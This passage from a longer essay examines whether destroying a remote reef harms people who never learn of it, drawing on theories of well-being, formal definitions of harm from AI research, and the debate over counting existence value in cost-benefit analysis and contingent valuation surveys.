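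Nagel also describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but most people would call the injury a terrible misfortune for him. The example shows that a person can be harmed without being aware of it, but it doesn't refute the experience requirement, because the man's experiences are very different from what they would have been without the injury. The betrayed man is a better counterexample, since his life could feel exactly the same if his friends were loyal.

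Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give people any experience they desire. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that they are there, and think they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life. He suggests that we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

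In a later version, from 1989, Nozick describes a man who takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. Critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would wish such a life on a child. Nozick concludes that "we care about what is actually the case", since the man wants his wife to be faithful and doesn't merely want to enjoy thinking that she is.

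Admirers who don't know the reef is gone are in a similar position on a much smaller scale, because they still take pleasure in it. But they have no other connection with the reef, whereas the deceived man is wrong about his own work and family. A person could agree with Nozick about the man and still doubt that the vehicles have harmed the admirers.

### Replies from hedonists

Hedonists hold that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, so they accept the experience requirement. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) points out that Nozick's argument needs the extra premise that people necessarily desire whatever contributes most to their well-being. A person might refuse the machine in order to do some good in the world, while accepting that life inside it would be better for them. Their refusal would show what they want, but the hedonist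 could still be right about what makes their life go well.

Hedonists can also question the intuitions. In real life, friends who despise a man will sooner or later treat him worse, and people may find it hard to imagine that the betrayed man's friends never do. Similarly, some people may turn down the machine because they dislike drastic changes or expect it to break down, even though they are supposed to set practical worries aside.

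Lin (2016) writes in *How To Use the Experience Machine* that many philosophers have come to think the machine doesn't count against hedonism at all. Lin thinks it gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't refute it. He recommends comparing two lives that are identical from the inside, instead of asking whether anyone would plug in. This avoids an extra premise about choice, because nobody in the comparison has to choose anything.

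We can apply Lin's test to the reef by comparing two admirers who have the same experiences from birth to death, but only one of whom loves a reef that survives. Many people would say that a husband whose wife was unfaithful had a worse life than one whose wife was faithful, even if the two men had the same experiences. It seems much less compelling to say that the admirer whose reef was lost had the worse life.

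A positive argument for the experience requirement is that it would explain why rocks and rivers, which have no experiences, have no well-being. But a theory that bases well-being on desires can explain this too, as long as only conscious beings have desires. Betrayal remains a good reason to doubt the requirement. But even if we reject it, showing that the reef's destruction harms someone takes a theory of which unseen events affect a person's well-being.

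### Getting what you want without knowing it

According to the simplest desire-satisfaction theory, which Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), a person's life goes better when they get what they want and worse when they don't, and stronger desires count for more. A desire is satisfied if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. On this view, the reef's admirers become worse off as soon as the vehicles crush it, even if they don't know it has happened.

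Most desire theorists count a desire only if the person wants the thing for its own sake. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Similarly, someone who wanted the reef to survive only as a source of new medicines loses nothing if the reef dies and its corals turn out to have contained none. Someone with an existence preference wants the reef to exist for its own sake, so their desire still counts.

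Economics moved towards this theory during the twentieth century. According to Heathwood, the early welfare economist Arthur Pigou thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and used people's desires to measure those states in money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. This change may help explain why, in Larson's work on existence value, the verbal definition refers to enjoyment but the formula refers to the actual condition of the reef.

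### Parfit's stranger on the train

The best-known objection to the simple theory comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever knowing. If every desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

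The meeting takes place on a train in an earlier part of the same book, so philosophers usually call the example "the stranger on the train". Here, "the patient" is the sick person and "the traveller" is the person who feels sympathy, to avoid confusion with the strangers in the reef example.

The traveller's case is the closest of these examples to a pure existence preference. The betrayed man has a stake in how his friends treat him, and the deceived artist has a stake in his work. The traveller wants something for its own sake, has no part in bringing it about, gains nothing practical from it and never learns whether it happened. The same is true of the uninformed admirers. If the cure does not benefit the traveller, it is hard to see why the loss of the reef should harm the admirers.

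The two cases differ. The traveller's sympathy might last an afternoon, whereas an admirer may have loved the reef for thirty years. The traveller example also concerns a benefit rather than a harm, although Parfit has a parallel case in which an avalanche kills the child of an exile who will never hear of it. He says this is not bad for the exile on the theory he prefers to the simple one. More importantly, the cure is obviously good for the patient, so there is plenty of reason to want it even if it doesn't benefit the traveller. Corals probably have no well-being, so if their destruction doesn't harm the admirers, it may not be bad for anyone except the fishers and the fish.

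Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, notes that the problem still has no generally accepted solution. Some philosophers accept that the cure makes the traveller's life go better, but most have tried to restrict which desires count.

### Desires about one's own life

Parfit's revised theory, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. It excludes the traveller's desire, which is about somebody else. A man's desire that his wife not deceive him is about his own life, so on this theory her deception is bad for him even if he never discovers it.

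An admirer could try to avoid the restriction by saying, "I want to live in a world that contains this reef." Parfit considers a similar claim by the exile, who says he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this isn't a desire about the exile's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where somebody later cut a cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius. On this view, crushing the reef likewise changes what is true of the admirer without anything happening to the admirer.

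The result is different if the exile worked hard to bring his children up well and their lives go badly because of his mistakes. Parfit holds that on the Success Theory his life is then worse, even though he never knows, because he has failed at something he tried to do. This suggests that if the vehicles crush the reef, an uninformed admirer who spent ten years campaigning to protect it has failed at a major project, while one who cared deeply but only read an article about it has not.

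It is hard to say exactly which desires are about one's own life. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that cannot be the case at a time when the person does not exist. The reef can exist without its admirers, so this rule would exclude even the campaigner's desire that it survive. Heathwood objects that both Parfit's restriction and Overvold's exclude too much. Many fans want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems good for them even though the desire is about the team.

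### Requiring awareness or belief

Another repair counts a satisfied desire only if the person knows or believes that it is satisfied. Not all the philosophers who raised the problem of remote desires accept this. L. W. Sumner found it hard to see how a distant event could make a person's life go better if it had no discernible effect on them. James Griffin agreed that the simple theory counts far too much, but he thought that someone who cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected makes you worse off even if you don't find out. He objected to counting events that don't affect a person's life at all, so he did not require awareness.

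Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, first proposes an awareness requirement and then settles on a theory that requires only belief. Suppose an admirer's desire that the reef exist has a strength of 5. On this theory, the desire contributes 5 to her well-being while she believes that the reef exists and −5 once she believes that it is gone. Crushing the reef doesn't affect her well-being until she hears about it, so a company that covered up the damage would spare her any loss. A false report would lower her well-being by the same 10 points as a true one.

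*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that a satisfied desire benefits someone only while they are aware that it is satisfied. Mere belief isn't enough, it argues, because people can't improve their lives by deceiving themselves, and a theory that counted belief alone would no longer depend on whether desires are satisfied. In its example, the twins Ann and Beth both want their town to refurbish its park. The work is under way, but only Ann knows, and she seems better off. The paper adds that requiring awareness explains why it would be foolish to accept a dollar in exchange for forgetting that all one's desires are satisfied.

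On this version, an admirer can lose well-being when the reef is destroyed, even if she never finds out. Awareness is a kind of knowledge, and nobody can know that a reef exists after it has gone. An admirer who knew about the healthy reef was benefiting from it, at least while she had it in mind. When the vehicles crush it, she stops benefiting and her well-being falls from 5 to 0, although her experience stays the same. A view can therefore require awareness for a benefit without accepting the experience requirement.

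The belief version implies that a spouse's undiscovered affair harms nobody, and implications like this made people doubt the experience requirement in the first place. The awareness version at least allows that the betrayed spouse has lost a benefit.

### People who had no desire about the reef

Strangers have no desires about the reef that its destruction could frustrate. If well-being depends on people's actual desires, then these strangers are equally well off whether or not the reef survives. This fits the common thought that it is hard to benefit people by giving them things they will never take an interest in.

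Some desire theorists use the desires people would have if they were fully informed, rather than their actual desires. They do this to handle mistakes, such as a man wanting cherry pie because he doesn't know he is allergic to cherries. This version of the theory seems to cover people who never learn of an AI system's side effects, but it also includes the desires they might have about everything else they have never heard of.

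Griffin's objection to the informed theory applies here too. He might want caviar if he had educated his palate, but giving it to him now would not benefit him. Some theorists answer by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual, uninformed one. That change probably excludes the strangers again. A stranger's informed self would want the reef to survive for the reef's sake, and it is unclear why she would want it for the sake of her actual self, who will never hear of it.

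Strangers could also lose the chance to learn about the reef. Nagel thinks unrealised possibilities can be misfortunes, but he says we have to set some limit on how remote they can be. A woman who was about to see a film about the reef has lost something definite, while a man who had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever reading about it has lost almost nothing.

The table shows what each view implies about the four groups, assuming that the losses never affect the experience of uninformed admirers or strangers.

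| What affects well-being | Fishers | Informed admirers | Uninformed admirers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | Harmed | Harmed by distress | Not harmed | Not harmed |
| All actual desires | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed | Not harmed |
| Desires about one's own life | Harmed | Harmed by distress | Harmed if protecting the reef was their project | Not harmed |
| Belief that desires are satisfied | Harmed | Harmed | Not harmed | Not harmed |
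| Awareness that desires are satisfied | Harmed | Harmed | Lose a benefit | Not harmed |
| Desires people would have if fully informed | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed on the simplest version |

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

On all these views, the question is whether the loss makes people worse off. But someone can care about a thing without being worse off when it is destroyed. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticised economists for treating caring about something and being made worse off by its loss as the same. As Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his argument rests on distinguishing three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment.

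Sen's own example is torture. If hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, you feel sympathy, and helping them would relieve your distress too. If you don't feel any worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose something they expect to leave them worse off.

Admirers of the reef may want it protected for their own benefit or on principle. One may love thinking about it and be miserable when it is gone. Another may believe that people should not destroy ancient living things, yet feel no worse about their own life after learning of the loss. Each might give $50 to protect the reef, so the size of the donation wouldn't show how much well-being was at stake. The distinction also applies to admirers who never learn of the loss, because someone whose commitment to the reef never depended on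 personal benefit has no obvious reason to want its protection to depend on whether they would find out.

Someone can therefore accept that an unseen loss harms nobody and still think it matters. The admirers had a real preference, and the vehicles frustrated it. Whether public decisions should give weight to such preferences is a separate question from whether frustrating them lowers anyone's well-being.

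A defender of the simple desire theory could reply that every frustrated desire lowers well-being, including desires based on principle. That reply makes some ordinary sacrifices hard to describe. A person who tells the truth and suffers greatly for it may be doing what they most want, and yet be worse off. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that people find truly appealing. Someone who grudgingly does their duty would then gain nothing from doing it, while someone devoted to justice could benefit from a just outcome. By the same test, the loss of the reef would harm an admirer who loves it, but not someone who supports its protection only out of duty.

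### Formal definitions of harm in AI research

AI researchers have turned the philosophical account of harm into formulas. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the system had taken some default action. In a simplified form, the harm is:

harm = Σ over y* of P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y))

Here a is the action the system took and y is the outcome. Each y* is an outcome the default action might have produced, and P is its probability given what happened. U is the affected person's utility. The maximum counts only cases where the person would have been better off under the default, so benefits in other cases cannot cancel out the harm.

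Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover. Compared with no treatment, the first causes no harm, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have lived. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, accepting a 2 percent smaller effect on symptoms reduced expected harm by 90 percent.

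The formula doesn't require the person to know about the harm. Neither does later work on systems that help experts classify things by narrowing down the options. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts harm only when experts would have made the right prediction on their own. An expert whom the system leads into a mistake may never learn that they would have been right without it.

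The result for the reef depends on the utility function U, which Richens and colleagues define over states of the environment. Suppose an admirer's utility is 1 if the reef is intact and 0 if it is not, and the default action is to take the long way round. If the vehicles take the shortcut, the harm is 1, whether or not the admirer hears about it. The simple desire theory gives the same verdict and has the same problems. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined someone who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is prime, a machine that splits one atom into two makes the number even, so according to the formula it harms this person.

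Now suppose U depends only on experience. The admirer's utility is 1 while she believes the reef is intact and 0.4 if she learns that it is gone. If she has a 5 percent chance of learning, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If a company hid the damage and so cut that chance to 1 percent, the expected harm would fall to 0.006. Under this U, secrecy protects the admirer almost as well as driving around the reef would.

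A designer has options besides these two. A state of the world includes what people know, so U could be defined as 1 only when the reef is intact and the admirer knows it is, which would reproduce the verdict of the awareness theory. A designer could also count only desires about a person's own life, although somebody would have to decide which desires those are.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

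- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default level distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. A man who keeps his golf clubs doesn't push his friend below the default, because the friend has no reason to expect them. A waiter in the United States does expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none may harm him. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the level and think reasonable people can disagree about it. If the admirers, who live inland, can reasonably expect a distant reef to go on existing, crushing it takes them below the default. Otherwise, they aren't harmed under the definition, even when their utility depends on the reef itself.

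The two definitions can also give different results for the vehicles. If the company treats the shortcut as the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero whatever happens to the corals. Beckers and colleagues avoid this because their default level need not match the result of any particular action. The results also differ if a trawler would have destroyed the reef an hour later. Richens and colleagues' simple formula then gives no lasting harm, since the admirers would have lost the reef anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the trawler did not destroy it, and conclude that the vehicles caused the loss. Richens and colleagues have a more general formula that can give the same answer, but its user has to choose which causal paths to include.

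Beckers and colleagues usually take U to be the utility function of the person affected, but they allow exceptions. To decide whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream, they would accept the parent's utility function in place of the child's. A designer could likewise use an informed person's utility function for the strangers, who would then count as harmed under the formula even though they had never wanted anything from the reef.

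## Whether existence preferences should count in a public total

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make the company send its vehicles around the ridge. Its economists would probably do a benefit–cost analysis. They would estimate how much each person would pay for the reef to survive and compare the total with the cost of the longer route. But first they have to decide which people and which preferences to count. Economists call this the question of standing.

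People harmed by a policy don't automatically have standing, which is a claim to be counted in the public total. Better locks leave burglars worse off, but few people would subtract the burglars' losses from the benefits of the locks. Conversely, someone who supports protecting a reef out of what Sen calls commitment, rather than for their own welfare, may be no worse off if the reef is lost. A government could still give that person's preference some weight, as it does when it counts votes.

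### Preferences whatever the motive

In the standard framework, as Boardman and colleagues describe it, willingness to pay is a comprehensive measure of a policy's benefits to society, and it counts regardless of motive. When economists value a bridge, they don't ask whether people will cross it to see a sick parent or to gamble. The economist Raymond Kopp argued in *Why Existence Value Should Be Used in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1992) that existence value should be treated the same way. If people would give up money to keep a reef in existence, the reef has economic value, whether they love it or think they have a duty to it.

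The amounts people would pay to save the reef can be added together because its existence is a public good. Breedlove (1999), in *Natural Resources*, a report for the US Congress, defines public goods as things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. If 10 million households would each pay 50 cents to save the reef, the total is $5 million, which could easily exceed the value of the fishers' catch.

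Remote places have few visitors, which is partly why they stay pristine. Randall (1993), in *Passive-use values and contingent valuation*, argues that leaving out non-use values would encourage too much risk to nature overall and steer the riskiest activities towards the most pristine places. Suppose the company has to cross one of two reefs. Divers visit the first, which has a use value of $1 million and an existence value of $2 million. Hardly anyone visits the second, which has a use value of $100,000 and an existence value of $8 million. An analyst who counts only use value will send the vehicles over the second reef, destroying $8.1 million of value to save $3 million.

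Randall's example is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. A group that included the economist Daniel McFadden put the value of lost recreational visits to Prince William Sound at $3.8 million, while Exxon reportedly spent about $3 billion on cleaning up. The law let polluters avoid restoration if its cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the value of what they would restore. Randall thought a cleanup on that scale would surely fail the test if only visits counted.

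Dana (2004), in *Existence Value and Federal Preservation Regulation*, compares the loss of existence value to pollution that drifts across a state line. Some Americans lose a sense of well-being when a natural resource disappears in a state where they don't live. A state that approves a mine has little reason to consider these people, because they vote elsewhere. Dana reasons that federal rules to prevent such losses can raise total welfare just as much as rules against physical spillovers.

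Randall calls the case for counting existence values principled and the case against it entirely pragmatic, because his opponents in the oil industry mainly attacked the surveys used to measure those values. Other critics object on principle, and better surveys would not answer their objections.

### *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*

A US appeals court had to rule on existence value in 1989. The Superfund law of 1980 lets governments recover money from polluters for damage to natural resources, and Congress left the Department of the Interior to decide how to calculate the amount. Interior's rules let officials estimate option and existence values only when they could find no use value. Under such a rule, a few fishing boats above the reef could lower its calculated value. If their catch were worth $200,000, officials would count that and ignore the $5 million.

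Ten states, three environmental organisations, a chemical trade association, a manufacturer and an electric utility challenged the rules. In *Natural Resource Damages*, Kopp, Portney and Smith (1990) identify five issues in the case that involved economic values and policies. The court upheld Interior on two and overturned it on three.

The judges rejected the restriction on existence value partly because Congress had told Interior to consider factors "including, but not limited to" use value, so the mention of use value did not justify excluding other factors. Interior had also failed to explain why it did not classify option and existence values as a form of use value, even though a draft by its own project team had done so. The judges wrote that even if such use is passive, these values "reflect utility derived by humans from a resource", so on the face of it they belong in a damage assessment.

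The court took a similar view of market prices. Interior's method valued a fur seal at $15, the price of its pelt. Interior also treated a park's entrance fees as the park's value to the public. The judges called this fallacious because the government sets low fees to encourage visits. They allowed Interior to count only documented uses when calculating use value, but held that governments could recover the cost of restoring a resource even if it had no documented use.

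*Ohio* is strong authority on what Congress wanted, but weaker authority on what a government ought to count. The judges were interpreting a statute, and they let Interior rank methods by reliability. The phrase about utility also leaves it unclear whether a loss to the uninformed admirers counts. They derive utility from the reef while it exists, but the judges had no reason to consider whether people lose utility when they never hear of the damage.

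### Moral judgements as preferences

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks economists make a category mistake when they put a price on existence preferences. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Mineral King, a valley in California where Disney had planned a ski resort. Few students had visited the wild valley or expected to, and many more would have gone to the resort. Yet nearly all of them thought building the resort would be wrong.

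Sagoff concludes that the students had wants as consumers and opinions as citizens, and that the opinions were not just more wants. An opinion about what is right can be mistaken, and people assess it by looking at the reasons for it. A jury, for example, doesn't ask how much each side would pay for the verdict. If some admirers would pay $50 because they wrongly believe that the reef produces much of the world's oxygen, the right response is to correct them rather than add their $50 to the total.

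Supporters of existence value can reply that ordinary prices contain moral judgements too. Many people pay extra for free-range eggs because they think cages are cruel, and economists don't subtract that extra from the value of the eggs. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), argue that people lose welfare when officials override their moral values, and that willingness to pay is the best measure of this loss. They accept that preventing such losses is not the main reason to protect moral values.

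Posner and Sunstein's reply works well for informed admirers, who may be angry or ashamed about the loss of the reef. For people who never hear of it, the reply works only if well-being can fall without their noticing. The comparison with eggs has a similar limit, because a shopper who pays for free-range eggs gets at least a clear conscience in return.

Sagoff's argument doesn't imply that the reef is worthless. He would have citizens and legislators debate whether to protect it, and they might forbid the shortcut. That is a reasonable alternative if the debate takes place. But if officials choose the route by comparing totals and no law covers the reef, leaving it out of the total gives it a value of zero.

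### The lack of a natural limit

Kopp was replying to Donald Rosenthal and Robert Nelson's *Why Existence Value Should Not Be Used in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1992), published in the same journal issue. One of their objections is that existence value has no natural limit, since people can care about the existence of almost anything. A person in Chicago might value the reef, but might equally value knowing that a logging town in Oregon still cuts timber as it did a century ago. An analyst who counts only the first preference biases the result towards preservation.

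Breedlove reports a related complaint, that the use of natural resources brings economic and social benefits which price and quantity don't capture. Critics therefore say that existence values are not comparable with ordinary measures of use. If the estimated value of timber excludes the way of life that logging supports in a town, then perhaps the estimate for the forest should exclude the value people place on its existence.

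The obvious remedy is to count both preferences. Many things could have existence value, but that is no more worrying than the fact that many things could have a price, and for most of them the value will be close to zero. An analyst also needs to consider only what the decision would change. The vehicles' route doesn't affect the logging town, so the town doesn't belong in that analysis.

Income also limits the total. Suppose the world has 10,000 reefs and a household would pay at most $200 a year to protect them all, an average of 2 cents per reef. If 10,000 analysts each asked the household about a different reef, it might say $5 every time, for a total of $50,000. The objection is strong against analysts who value one thing at a time and then add up the results.

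Analysts could restrict existence value to unique things. Boardman and colleagues think that for many, perhaps most, policies, estimates from behaviour capture everything people would pay, and that the exceptions mainly involve unique environmental resources. Uniqueness is a sensible guide to where to look for existence value, but a weak test of whether a preference should count. An ordinary pebble is unique in some respect, but analysts can ignore it because nobody cares about it.

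### Counting the same welfare twice

Some people want the reef protected because they sympathise with the fishers. The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that adding their payments to the fishers' payments counts the same welfare twice.

Ana fishes above the reef and would pay up to $100 to protect it. Ben lives inland and doesn't care about coral, but he likes Ana and would give up 50 cents to make her a dollar better off. Protecting the reef at no cost to Ana would make her $100 better off, so Ben would pay $50 for that. The two amounts add up to $150. Protection costs $120, so it seems worth buying.

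But somebody has to pay the $120. Say Ana pays t dollars and Ben pays the rest:

Ana's gain = 100 − t

Ben's gain = 0.5 × (100 − t) − (120 − t) = 0.5t − 70

Ana loses if she pays more than $100, and Ben loses if she pays less than $140, so no division of the cost leaves both at least as well off as before. If she pays $100, for example, she breaks even and he is $20 worse off. The total of $150 was misleading because it included the $50 value Ben put on a $100 gain for Ana, and that gain shrinks with every dollar she pays.

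The analyst should leave out Ben's $50 and compare Ana's $100 with the cost of $120, because Ben's sympathy can't justify protection that costs more than it is worth to Ana. It only adds to the benefit of protection that is already worthwhile. If protection cost $90, for example, Ana could pay the whole bill and gain $10, and Ben's pleasure at her gain would be worth $5 to him.

An analyst who counts sympathy has to count it on the cost side too. Suppose the company bears the $120 cost, and Ben cares about its owners as much as he cares about Ana. He would then pay $60 to spare them the expense, which brings total costs to $180. Benefits are $150, so the project still fails.

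Ben might instead want Ana to keep fishing, however well off she is otherwise, and be willing to pay $50 for that. His $50 then doesn't shrink when she contributes. If Ana pays $80 and Ben pays $40, she gains $20 and he gains $10. The total of $150 gives the right answer, and the analyst should include Ben's $50. The same holds if Ben cares about the corals themselves.

| What Ben cares about | What happens to his $50 when Ana pays | Add it to the total? | Is protection worth $120? |
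|---|---|---|---|
| How well off Ana is | It shrinks as her gain shrinks | No | No |
| Whether Ana can fish | It stays the same | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the reef exists | It stays the same | Yes | Yes |

In *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?* (1997), Kenneth McConnell answers the double-counting objection by distinguishing two kinds of concern for other people. Concern for their general well-being doesn't need to be counted separately in the total, while concern for their use of a particular resource does. Economists call the second motive paternalistic altruism, because the altruist cares about what someone has rather than how well off that person feels.

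The objection therefore removes only part of non-use value. It doesn't apply to a pure existence preference, because Ben's concern for the corals doesn't duplicate anyone else's payment. A grandmother's bequest value should be left out of the total if she wants her grandchildren to be well off in general, but counted if she specifically wants them to have the reef.

All three versions of Ben would give a surveyor the same figure of $50, so the analyst needs another question to tell them apart, such as what he would pay for Ana to receive $100 in cash. If he cares only about how well off she is, he would again pay $50. If he cares about her fishing or the corals, he would pay nothing.

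### Preferences about how other people live

If Ben wants Ana to fish, including his $50 in the total raises another problem. Ana might prefer to sell her boat and take a job ashore, and the total would count his opinion about her life alongside hers.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting such preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person enjoys, from external preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities other people get. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who don't swim support the pool because they admire athletes, and others because they think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts these preferences, swimmers get extra weight and theatregoers lose out because of what other people think of them. Dworkin thought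 this was incompatible with treating everyone as an equal.

Dworkin's argument conflicts with the arithmetic about Ana and Ben, which requires the analyst to include Ben's payment for Ana's fishing. The arithmetic shows whether people could divide the cost so that everyone would accept the project, judging by their own preferences, while Dworkin asks whether a government should let one person's prospects depend on what others think of how that person lives. Someone who accepts his argument has to reject some projects that everyone involved would have agreed to pay for.

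Most existence preferences for the reef are not external in this sense, because wanting the corals to survive is not a view about what other people should have. Dworkin later put such preferences in a separate category, which he called impersonal preferences, in a 1981 essay on equality of welfare. One of his examples was caring about the conservation of beauty that one will never see. He doubted that society should give people extra resources when such hopes fail. But his doubt was about compensating individuals, and a government can protect a reef without compensating the people who admire it.

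Dworkin's objection applies to what a preference is about, not to whether acting on it burdens other people, as government action on almost any preference will. Protecting the reef forces the company to take a longer route, whether the government does it for the fishers or for people who simply want the reef to exist.

The objection is stronger when the thing people want to exist includes other people. Suppose a million city dwellers would each pay $10 for a remote fishing village to stay exactly as it is, without electricity. Their total of $10 million could easily exceed what 200 villagers would pay for power lines. It seems right to exclude the city dwellers' preference, or at least to give the villagers a veto, even though that preference has the same form as any other existence preference.

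### People who want the reef gone

If motives don't matter, a wish for something not to exist should count too. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $10 to keep a reef, and 200 others, who believe it is cursed, would each pay $30 to have it destroyed. The reef's net existence value is then $10,000 minus $6,000, or $4,000. With 400 opponents it would be minus $2,000, and an analyst would record the reef's destruction as a benefit.

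Many people will want to reject that result, and economists and philosophers have proposed excluding some hostile preferences. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference-based utilitarianism, excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, because he thought concern for others can't oblige anyone to help people hurt each other. His rule would exclude the preference of someone who wants a minority's shrine destroyed out of hatred for the worshippers. It wouldn't exclude the preferences of the people who believe in the curse, because they wish nobody any harm.

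Excluding people whose dislike of a reef rests on a false belief would be more promising, but the same test would remove admirers with false beliefs about the reef. It also wouldn't exclude someone who simply finds coral ugly. In a total that rests only on preferences, I see no good reason to count love of a reef and ignore dislike of it.

Someone who thinks the reef deserves protection anyway has to appeal to something other than preferences, such as the reef's value in itself. Irreversibility partly supports keeping the reef, because its opponents can try again next year if the government keeps it, whereas crushing it is final. But that is a reason to wait, not a reason to give the admirers' preferences more weight.

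People can also pay for something they would rather nobody had. Baker and Sunstein, in *The Coordination Value of Regulation*, point out that a person might pay one amount for a good that other people have, and another amount for nobody to have it. They also describe the opposite problem: a person might pay far more to protect an endangered species if many others were paying too, partly because a lone contribution seems futile. In both cases, an analyst should ask what people would pay for a collective decision, because what they would pay on their own is a poor guide to that amount.

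### Whether existence values spoil the total

In *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, the economist Seth Binder concludes that including existence values inevitably compromises three qualities that supporters of benefit–cost analysis prize: objectivity, commensurability (whether the values share a common scale) and moral salience (whether they matter morally). Some critics of existence value reject benefit–cost analysis or surveys altogether, but Binder accepts both.

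The earlier cases make this conclusion plausible. Sagoff's students held opinions that don't convert easily into dollars, and the people who believe in the curse have a preference with doubtful moral weight. But a total can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In the example of the two reefs, the analyst who counted only use value had a simpler calculation but chose the more destructive route. A government could instead report existence value on a separate line, so that officials can see whether it changes the result.

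### Circular A-4

US agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023) announced a new version, replacing the one from 2003. The new version lasted about fifteen months. On January 31, 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. The White House lists the memorandum that did so, M-25-15, under February 12, 2025.

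The guidance still includes non-use value after the return to the 2003 text, which covers bequest and existence values and warns that overlooking them may significantly understate a regulation's benefits or costs. The text also treats altruism much as the example of Ana and Ben suggests. Agencies don't need to measure a general concern for others, because it adds equally to benefits and costs, but they should consider selective altruism for both.

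The 2003 text also limits whose preferences count. Agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The main analysis of a rule to protect the reef would therefore include the preferences of an admirer in Ohio but not those of an equally devoted admirer in Ontario.

Even a large existence value may not be enough to get a rule adopted. The 2025 order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, unless the law prohibits it. It also capped the total cost of new regulations for that fiscal year, net of savings from repeals, and provided for limits in later years. The cap applies only to costs, so an agency can't offset a rule's cost by showing that millions of people would pay to keep the reef.

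## How a survey puts a figure on non-use value

An agency that follows Circular A-4 and includes non-use value needs a figure for it, which usually comes from a contingent valuation survey.

The best-known survey of non-use value followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On March 24, 1989, the tanker hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska sued Exxon and commissioned a survey to put a dollar figure on the harm to Americans who made no use of the Sound.

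### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

A survey can try to estimate either willingness to pay or willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for a loss. Economists define both with the expenditure function m(p, q, u), the smallest income that lets a person reach well-being u when prices are p and the reef is in condition q.

Let q₀ be the intact reef and q₁ the crushed one. A person's well-being is u₀ before the loss and u₁ after it, with the same income both times. For a loss, the definitions that Carson and Hanemann use come to this:

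willingness to accept = m(p, q₁, u₀) − m(p, q₀, u₀)

willingness to pay = m(p, q₁, u₁) − m(p, q₀, u₁)

Each line gives the extra income a person needs when the reef is crushed rather than intact. Willingness to accept is the amount that keeps the person as well off as before the loss, while willingness to pay is the amount that leaves them only as well off as they would be if the loss happened.

Suppose an admirer of the reef has an income of $40,000. If the reef were crushed, she would need $40,300 to be as well off as before, so her willingness to accept is $300. If the reef stayed intact but her income fell to $39,900, she would be as badly off as if the reef were crushed with her income unchanged, so she would pay at most $100 to prevent the loss.

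The two amounts can be much further apart than this. Nobody can pay more than their income, but no such limit applies to compensation, and a devoted admirer might turn down $1 million. In *Contingent Valuation*, the economist Richard Carson (2012) explains that the gap depends largely on how well things people can buy make up for what they have lost. The two amounts will be close if a trip to an aquarium would console the admirer, but they may be very different if nothing she could buy would console her. Critics have treated such gaps as evidence that surveys are unreliable, but Carson cites a review that found similar gaps when people traded real goods.

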